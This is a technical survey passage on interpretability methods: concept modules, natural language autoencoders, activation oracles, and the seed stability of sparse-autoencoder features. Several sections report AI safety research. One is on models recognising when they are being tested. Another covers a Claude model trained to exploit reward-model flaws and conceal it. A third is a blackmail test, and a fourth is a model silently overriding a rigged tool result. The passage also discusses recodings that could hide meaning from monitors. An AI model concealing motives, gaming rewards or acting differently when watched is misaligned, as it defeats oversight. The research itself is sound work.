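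The module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computation, and found a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The method needs labelled data, so the team built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens using more than 33,000 concepts. The method also requires training a new model, so it cannot explain one that already exists.

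Madsen and colleagues report that their interpretability measures improved with scale. For instance, larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. But the exact sum covers only the last step of the computation. The layers before the concept module are a dense transformer, and the module does not show how they compute the concepts. If such a model answered "Austin" to the Dallas question, the sum could show that a Texas concept contributed, but not whether the model had derived Texas from Dallas or had activated the concept after already selecting Austin.

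## Whether plain-language descriptions of activations can be trusted

Steerling's concepts have names only because its developers trained the model to use them. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes the activations of an existing model in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presented the method. Users don't have to label features or read graphs. However, the sentences can be fluent but wrong.

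### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the target, which is the model under study. One pass works as follows:

1. Researchers run the target on some text and record its activation $h$ at one token, at a middle-to-late layer.
2. The *activation verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt in which $h$ takes the place of one token's vector. It writes an explanation $z$, made up of four or five short snippets of text.
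3. The *activation reconstructor*, a copy of the target cut off after the layer that produced $h$, reads $z$ and turns it back into an activation, $\text{AR}(z)$. It never sees the original text.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared distance between $h$ and $\text{AR}(z)$.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which explanations that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards and become more likely. The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

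$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Training that starts from plain copies of the target model is unstable, because the verbalizer has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both halves of the NLA on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and guesses what a model reading them might be "thinking about". The verbalizer thus learns its style from guesses by a model that never saw the activations. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for NLAs of three Claude models.

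### Why good reconstruction does not make the sentences true

The training objective does not require the words to have their ordinary meanings. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this with a relabelling. Suppose the verbalizer always swaps "rabbit" and "mouse", and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructions and the FVE stay the same, but a person reading the explanations is misled about rabbits and mice. The same argument applies to any reversible recoding of the text, so even the highest FVE cannot guarantee that the explanations will inform a reader correctly.

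The warm start and a penalty for drifting from it keep the explanations in readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the text's meaning.

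A plain-English description can identify an activation without explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of an explanation that lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The listed words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. Replacing the claim about bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, affects the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstructed activation.

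Denamganaï cites an experiment in which one NLA started training from deliberately implausible explanations and another had a normal warm start. Their FVEs were nearly the same, at 0.68 and 0.70, although only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. Most claims were therefore implausible even with the normal start.

### How often the descriptions are false

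To measure *confabulation*, the invention of false details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations into claims and check each against the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details. False claims were usually still related to the subject. For example, an explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention.

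False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat over training while reconstruction improved. If better reconstruction required more truthful sentences, the rate should have fallen. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show reliably whether any single claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a property of each claim rather than of the whole explanation.

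Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a more practical rule by comparing explanations across the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true, so the researchers read explanations for themes and give more weight to specific claims that recur. However, neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer produces every explanation, so a systematic mistake could recur as easily as a fact. The evidence also covers only claims about the input text, while the claims that matter most to interpretability are about what the model does with that text.

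One audit illustrates the rule. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then reused that answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing a feature for numbers ending in 91 outcompeting one for numbers ending in 92. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

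### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

An intervention can test an explanation more directly. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revisited this with Opus 4.6, which continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The experiment had four steps:

1. They verbalized the activation at the line break after "grab it". The explanation mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, although the model had not yet written the word.
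2. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
3. They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a direction $\Delta$.
4. They added this direction to the model's own activation at the line break, with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

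With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house", in roughly equal numbers. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result shows that the reconstructor can turn the rabbit part of the explanation into a direction that affects how the line ends. This is causal evidence of the same kind that steering with an SAE feature provides. It is weaker evidence that the model had a plan and the edit replaced it with another, because neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may just have made words from the edited text more likely. The formula also rescales $\Delta$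 to a chosen length, so even a small difference between the two reconstructions can become a strong intervention.

The experiment also does not validate the rest of the explanation, which quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives this phrase as an example of a hallucination.

A stricter test replaces the activation with a vector of the same length, reconstructed from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku produce "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain part of the failure, though the plan could also be spread over several tokens or be reconstructed poorly.

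In a second experiment, the researchers kept the desired answer out of the text. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers much more often than steering with a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures one of the model's beliefs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the same result could come from changing a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards one kind of answer. The behaviour is also brittle and did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

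### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

The most consequential use of NLAs so far has been to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use, and it may not mention the suspicion. In one simulated test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. Its written reasoning contained no doubts about the scenario, but an NLA explanation described the scenario as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

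Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no ground truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as aware if a grader flagged any one of them. Then they changed three things that should affect the model's suspicion:

- **Tests and real use.** Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of the real claude.ai conversations it checked.
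- **Steering.** Adding a direction for "this is a test" raised measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six.
- **Realism.** Rewriting test prompts to look more like ordinary requests left measured awareness the same or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise.

These results show that the measure tracks something that differs between tests and real use, but it may not be a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three changes in much the same way.

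The percentages are also hard to interpret. Each transcript has 50 explanations, so if 0.1% of explanations were false alarms, and these occurred independently, about 5% of transcripts would contain at least one. The measure can also miss awareness, since on the blackmail test the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written reasoning did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

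Anthropic advises corroborating an NLA's claims with other methods before trusting them fully. This works for the rigged tool, where researchers could check the claims against an attribution graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that there may be no independent answer to check against for hidden goals or strategic deception in a real model, where the advice matters most.

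### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test explanations on a model whose hidden motive they already know. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in a *reward model*, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data identified this motive in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The success rate is low, but it suggests that explanations can reveal things a model conceals. The result depended on the layer, as NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the reward model.

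Denamganaï tested whether explanations let a reader tell true accounts from false ones. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, processed conversations from the existing WildChat dataset, and an NLA for each model described one activation per conversation. Qwen2.5-7B also wrote short, true accounts of aspects of each conversation, and up to eight false versions of each account with one or two claims changed. A language model from a different family then tried to pick the true account using only the NLA's explanation. A score of 0% means the explanation didn't help, and 100% means the model always picked the true account.

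| What the judge read | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation | 12% | About 25% |
| Transcript of the conversation | 92–100% | 92–100% |

Explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an account came from. This fits the idea that reconstruction rewards telling activations apart, whether or not each claim is right. However, methods that read the activation directly also scored at most about 30%, so some of the loss may not come from the verbalizer.

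Another test concerned the model's own processing, which can't be determined from a transcript. Denamganaï placed hints in multiple-choice questions, then ran the model again without each hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. The test used only one token position per response, so explanations at other positions might have done better.

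### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* also receives activations and writes text, but it answers a question instead of giving an open-ended description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The examples were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activation.

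Training an oracle on questions with known answers checks its output against facts, which training on reconstruction does not do. But researchers can write such questions only about things they already know, so the oracle's answers about a model's hidden goals depend on how well this training generalises. The question can also prompt a plausible guess, a cue that an NLA does not get. For example, an oracle asked whether the model has inferred that the user is Russian can answer yes without using any information from the activation.

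The oracle sometimes generalises beyond its training. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. Its training data included no activations from fine-tuned models, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) reports much worse results on more realistic tasks. Almost half of the answers (49.4%) were too vague to be useful. Others were confidently wrong. On a problem about arranging plates, for example, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". The paper also describes *text inversion*, in which an oracle recovers nearby text from the activation and bases its answer on that text. To test for this, the researchers gave a model either a complete problem or one with information missing,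 and forced the same words at the point where they read the activations. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that some near-chance scores come from poor calibration. Oracles often output "No" by default, which hides useful differences in the probability of that answer. On a sycophancy-detection task, an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. This is only a partial reply, because the critics had already used AUC for their own sycophancy test and found at most 0.60.

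Better training data and activations from more layers made the oracles less vague and less likely to hallucinate, although Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal. They also suggest keeping an answer only when repeated samples agree. On the secret-word task, requiring 80% agreement among ten samples raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer.

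### Whether the text describes the target or the verbalizer

A verbalizer is a capable language model, so a correct answer may come from its own training rather than from the target model's activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two methods that preceded NLAs. They trained a target model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and neither method recovered any of these facts from the target's activations. In the reverse test, they trained only the verbalizer on the facts, and it still reported them as if they came from the target, with accuracies between 12% and 50%.

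Newer methods have done better on secrets that appear only in the target's weights. Karvonen and colleagues recovered biographical facts that fine-tuning had added to a model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve fine-tuned Taboo models, and the secret word appeared in the explanations at 14–27% of token positions. Pure text inversion can't produce a word that is absent from the text, though a language model might guess it from the hints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) verbalized the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's, which should remove much of what the two have in common. The method recovered the secret word for most of the models.

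Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since extended NLAs to use several layers and token positions and to reduce false claims in their explanations. These changes improved results on tests for hidden knowledge, misleading hints and silent fabrications. Scores on all their evaluations improved early in training, but further training sometimes made the explanations less useful for auditing.

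## How much learned features differ between training runs

Most interpretability methods need a fixed list of features, though natural language autoencoders don't. Anyone who explains a model with features relies on a *feature ontology*, a set of features treated as the units the model computes with. *Ontology stability* is the degree to which repeated runs of a method return the same feature ontology. Researchers have mostly measured it in SAEs. They train several that differ only in the *seed*, which sets the random numbers that training starts from, and compare their dictionaries.

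### Comparing two dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 30,511 in another. A comparison therefore has to pair the features up first:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the decoder vector of every feature in one dictionary and that of every feature in the other.
2. Pair the features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility.
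3. Report either the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7, or the average similarity of all pairs.

Suppose the first run learned four perpendicular directions in a four-dimensional space, and the second run learned P = (0, 0.96, 0, 0.28), Q = (0.96, 0, 0.28, 0), R = (0, 0.48, 0.64, 0.6) and S = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the first run's directions are the axes, each coordinate is a cosine similarity:

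| First run | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew text | 0 | **0.96** | 0 | 0.5 |
| Legal language | **0.96** | 0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Nutrition statements | 0 | 0.28 | **0.64** | 0.5 |
| DNA sequences | 0.28 | 0 | 0.6 | **0.5** |

Bold numbers mark the pairing with the highest total similarity. The DNA feature is closest to R, but pairing R with nutrition statements gives a higher total. Two of the four pairs pass the 0.7 threshold, so the dictionaries share 50% of their features. The average similarity is 3.06/4, or about 0.77. Some researchers instead match each feature to its nearest counterpart, even if another feature has the same one, which would give an average of 0.79.

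EleutherAI, a research group, chose a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 because it excluded more than 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder vectors led to different pairings, although it allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. Pairs well below the threshold can have little in common. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 matched a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. In another pair, with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparatives such as those followed by "than".

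### How many features two runs share

The most cited measurement comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025; ICLR 2026). They trained two top-k SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. A feature counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

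Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the number of unmatched features. With nine Pythia SAEs, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The trend fitted a curve that levels off above zero, so some features might remain unique no matter how many more SAEs are trained.

Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap with larger dictionaries and when more features could be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty were more stable than top-k SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

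A very small dictionary can be highly stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) repeated the comparison with SAEs of only 15 features and matched 93.3% of them on average. But larger dictionaries are not always less stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues increased dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 features and measured the share of features that almost never reappeared in other runs. That share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

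In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, so two runs would typically share about three quarters of their features. This is much higher than the earlier 42%, although both tests used a threshold of 0.7. The second test was easier because it compared only decoder vectors, and its dictionaries were half the size, so neither percentage should be taken as true of SAEs in general.

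### Why another team reports a score of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that high stability is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely. Their score, PW-MCC, is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of two dictionaries with $n$ features each:

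$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(a_i,\, a'_{\pi(i)})\big| .$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_{\pi(i)}$ are the paired decoder vectors. The absolute value means that vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. Top-k SAEs scored about 0.80, which looks like a rebuttal of the 30% figure, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
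|---|---|---|
| Score | Share of features that match at 0.7 or above on both encoder and decoder | Average similarity of paired decoder vectors |
| Pythia 160M | 42% (32,768 features) | 0.82 (16,384 features) |
| Larger model | 30% (Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features) | 0.79 (Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 features) |
| Activations | MLP | Residual stream |
| Training data for the Pythia SAEs | 8 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
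| Choice of settings | Not selected for stability | Highest stability score among those tried |

An average of 0.80 does not mean that two runs share 80% of their features. The small dictionaries above averaged 0.77 and shared half.

Scoring explains only part of the gap, since Song and colleagues' dictionaries seem to be more stable on either scale. In their breakdown for Pythia, 83% of pairs scored above 0.58 and the overall average was about 0.82, so at least half of all pairs must exceed 0.7. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, similarity averaged 0.72 for pairs on which encoder and decoder agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average must be below 0.72. The smaller size of Song and colleagues' dictionaries and the choice of settings probably helped. The amount of training data should have made them less stable, because Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases overlap.

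The studies also disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. On Pythia, Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs scored 0.47, far below their top-k SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues agree with Paulo and Belrose that ReLU SAEs are more stable. On GPT-2, with just over 60 features active per token, 81% of a ReLU SAE's features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, compared with 52% for a top-k SAE. The ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance against the top-k SAE's 89%.

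*Dead features*, which almost never activate, may account for part of the disagreement between runs. They receive little training, so their directions stay close to random and don't match any feature in another run. Song and colleagues found many of them in their ReLU SAEs, and each one lowers the average similarity between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues added a term to the training loss that gives dead features a training signal.

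### Which features reappear

Common features are much more stable than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' top-k SAEs for Pythia, the average similarity of paired features was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

Gerasimov and colleagues also had a language model label the features. Judging by the labels, unstable features often respond to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and constructions, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. In a test with 100 labels, GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

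Unstable features also contribute less to what the SAE captures. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones activate. Removing the unstable features still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing the stable ones.

That is reassuring for someone studying ordinary text, but less so for someone looking for a rare behaviour, because a feature can matter a great deal on a few inputs and barely affect average performance. Song and colleagues warn that researchers who favour stable features may overlook low-resource languages and infrequent behaviours.

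### What unrelated dictionaries would score

An average similarity means little without knowing what two random dictionaries would score. Each feature has thousands of possible counterparts, and the closest of them will be somewhat similar by luck. If $n$ random directions lie in a space of $d$ dimensions, the highest cosine similarity between a given direction and any of them is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}},$$

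which slightly overestimates the true value. With 32,768 candidates, this gives 0.16 in the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M and 0.40 in a space of 128 dimensions. An average of 0.4 would thus be well above chance in Pythia and no better than chance in the smaller space.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives a more exact random baseline and reports scores as multiples of it. In a 128-dimensional transformer trained on modular arithmetic, SAEs from different seeds reached an average nearest-match similarity of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random score. The 0.82 that Song and colleagues report for Pythia is only slightly higher, but it is about five times the rough estimate of the random score for a dictionary of that size.

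This correction barely changes the share of features above 0.7, because random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close. That share can still be misleading if the runs did not start independently. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. Features may match across those SAEs partly because of the shared seed.

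### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Researchers often judge an SAE by its reconstruction error, which can stop improving long before the dictionary becomes reproducible. In Liu's arithmetic model, reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Liu found the same pattern in three Pythia models.

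*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more extreme case, in which reconstruction could look finished after limited training on a stored set of activations while the similarity between decoder vectors from different runs was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the vectors more similar, but agreement lagged behind on when the features activate and what effects they have.

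Ghosh and colleagues measured how the amount of training data affects the two properties. They compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature:

| Training tokens | Shared with reference, BatchTopK SAE | Shared with reference, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
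| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a version of top-k that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. At 25 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE's reconstruction was already very close to that of the reference SAE, but it shared only about a sixth of its features with the reference. In two of three published examples, the paired features have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same seed. The overlap between independent runs could therefore be even lower.

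Undertraining may explain some of the instability of large dictionaries. Liu found that, with enough training, dictionaries of very different sizes on one layer of Pythia 410M all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random score. More training does not remove the instability entirely, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%.

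Similarity between runs can also peak early and then fall. Liu tested a common technique that restarts dead features during training. Similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then dropped below that of runs without the technique, so measuring stability only at epoch 10 would have led to the wrong conclusion. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, and these results suggest also reporting how stability changes during training.

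### Convincing labels on random networks

Paulo and Belrose found that many features without a counterpart in the other run had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Such a feature might be a real unit that the other run missed, but a good label is not enough to establish this, because features can receive good labels even in a network that has learned nothing.

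Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions with random weights. These weights were either the ones from before training began or random numbers similar in size to the trained weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. The researchers scored each label by how well the language model could use it to judge whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated the feature.

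The labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained networks in many settings, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's usual token vectors with random noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, and scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect bad labels, but a feature's label can score well even if the network has learned nothing.

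This happens because a random network responds to the same word in a similar way each time. An SAE can learn a feature for that word, and the label will correctly describe when the feature activates. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

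Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might instead be faithfully describing a simple computation that the random network performs, since even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. The label would then be true, but it would not be evidence of anything the model had learned.

Randomness in the SAE itself can also leave scores almost unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real language models but fixed either the encoder or decoder vectors at random values, or kept the decoder vectors close to random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing specific facts. The SAEs with decoder vectors fixed at random have no stability beyond chance, because another seed would give unrelated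 directions.

Later controls show that other measures can distinguish trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights. Label scores could still be high, but the share of stable features fell sharply. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in a model's raw activation dimensions instead of training an SAE. It detected none of 175 candidate features in random versions of Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 in a random Mistral model. These results suggest that the failure Heap and colleagues found is specific to certain methods and scores.

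Stability is therefore a useful check on labels, but it doesn't show that the model uses a feature, because a method can make the same mistake in every run. Song and colleagues stress that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness. Instability doesn't prove that a feature is false, either. They trained SAEs with room for 160 features on artificial data with 80 known features. Each SAE's best-matching features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77 because different runs had learned different near-copies of the same true features.

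## Why learned features differ and what can be done about it

An SAE can learn different features when its random starting weights change, because many dictionaries usually satisfy the training objective about equally well. This is partly due to the mathematics of sparse sums, and partly due to the sparsity penalty and the way the language model arranges its concepts.

### When a sparse description is unique

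A dictionary normally has far more features than the activation has dimensions, so some feature directions are combinations of others, and one activation can have several sparse descriptions. For example, a dictionary for two-dimensional activations might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is then both 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, and the sum of the third and fourth. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so the sparsity constraint in a top-k SAE, which limits only the number of active features, does not favor either.

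The standard guarantee against this uses the *spark* of a dictionary $D$, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Directions are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them equals zero, with weights that are not all zero. If an activation has a description with at most $m$ features, that description is the only one of its kind as long as

$$\text{spark}(D) > 2m.$$

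To see why, suppose that two different sets of $m$ features produced the same activation. Subtracting one description from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most $2m$ directions that equals zero, which the condition rules out. In the plane, any three directions are dependent, so the spark is 3, but the condition requires at least 5 for two active features.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, point out that computing the spark is NP-hard, so it is impractical to check whether a dictionary with thousands of features meets the spark condition. They also cite a proof by Song and colleagues that a top-k SAE would meet the condition if it had no reconstruction error, though real SAEs always have some.

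The condition also takes the dictionary as given, whereas an SAE has to learn it from data. If two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate them. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore exclude this case in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, where they derive conditions under which independent runs must nearly agree. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs can have the same features and the same accuracy but activate different features on the same input, so a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations.

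In their measurements on Pythia 160M, two top-k SAEs with 4,096 features had an average decoder similarity of 0.81 after matching, but on the same token, only about 40% of the features active in either SAE were active in both. This suggests that comparing decoder vectors alone can make two explanations of a token look more alike than they are.

### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE learns depend on the dictionary size researchers choose. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small by adding features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some of the added features reduced the reconstruction error because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. For instance, the dictionary of 1,536 features had one for "make sure" with no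 close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. Other features increased the error because the smaller SAE already represented the same information, and they helped only when they replaced the features that represented it.

Some of the replacements were narrower versions of an old feature, which is called *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues had seen a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Other replacements combined several old features. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, although they contain no new information.

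To test whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time. The decomposition is far from complete, since the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, but it suggests that the Einstein feature is not a basic unit.

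Splitting can also cause the more general feature to miss cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seems to represent "starts with S" but does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed its role. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "short" involves two perpendicular directions, one for starting with S and one for the word itself, each with strength 1. Two separate features have a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation with strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so its penalty is lower.

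The "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

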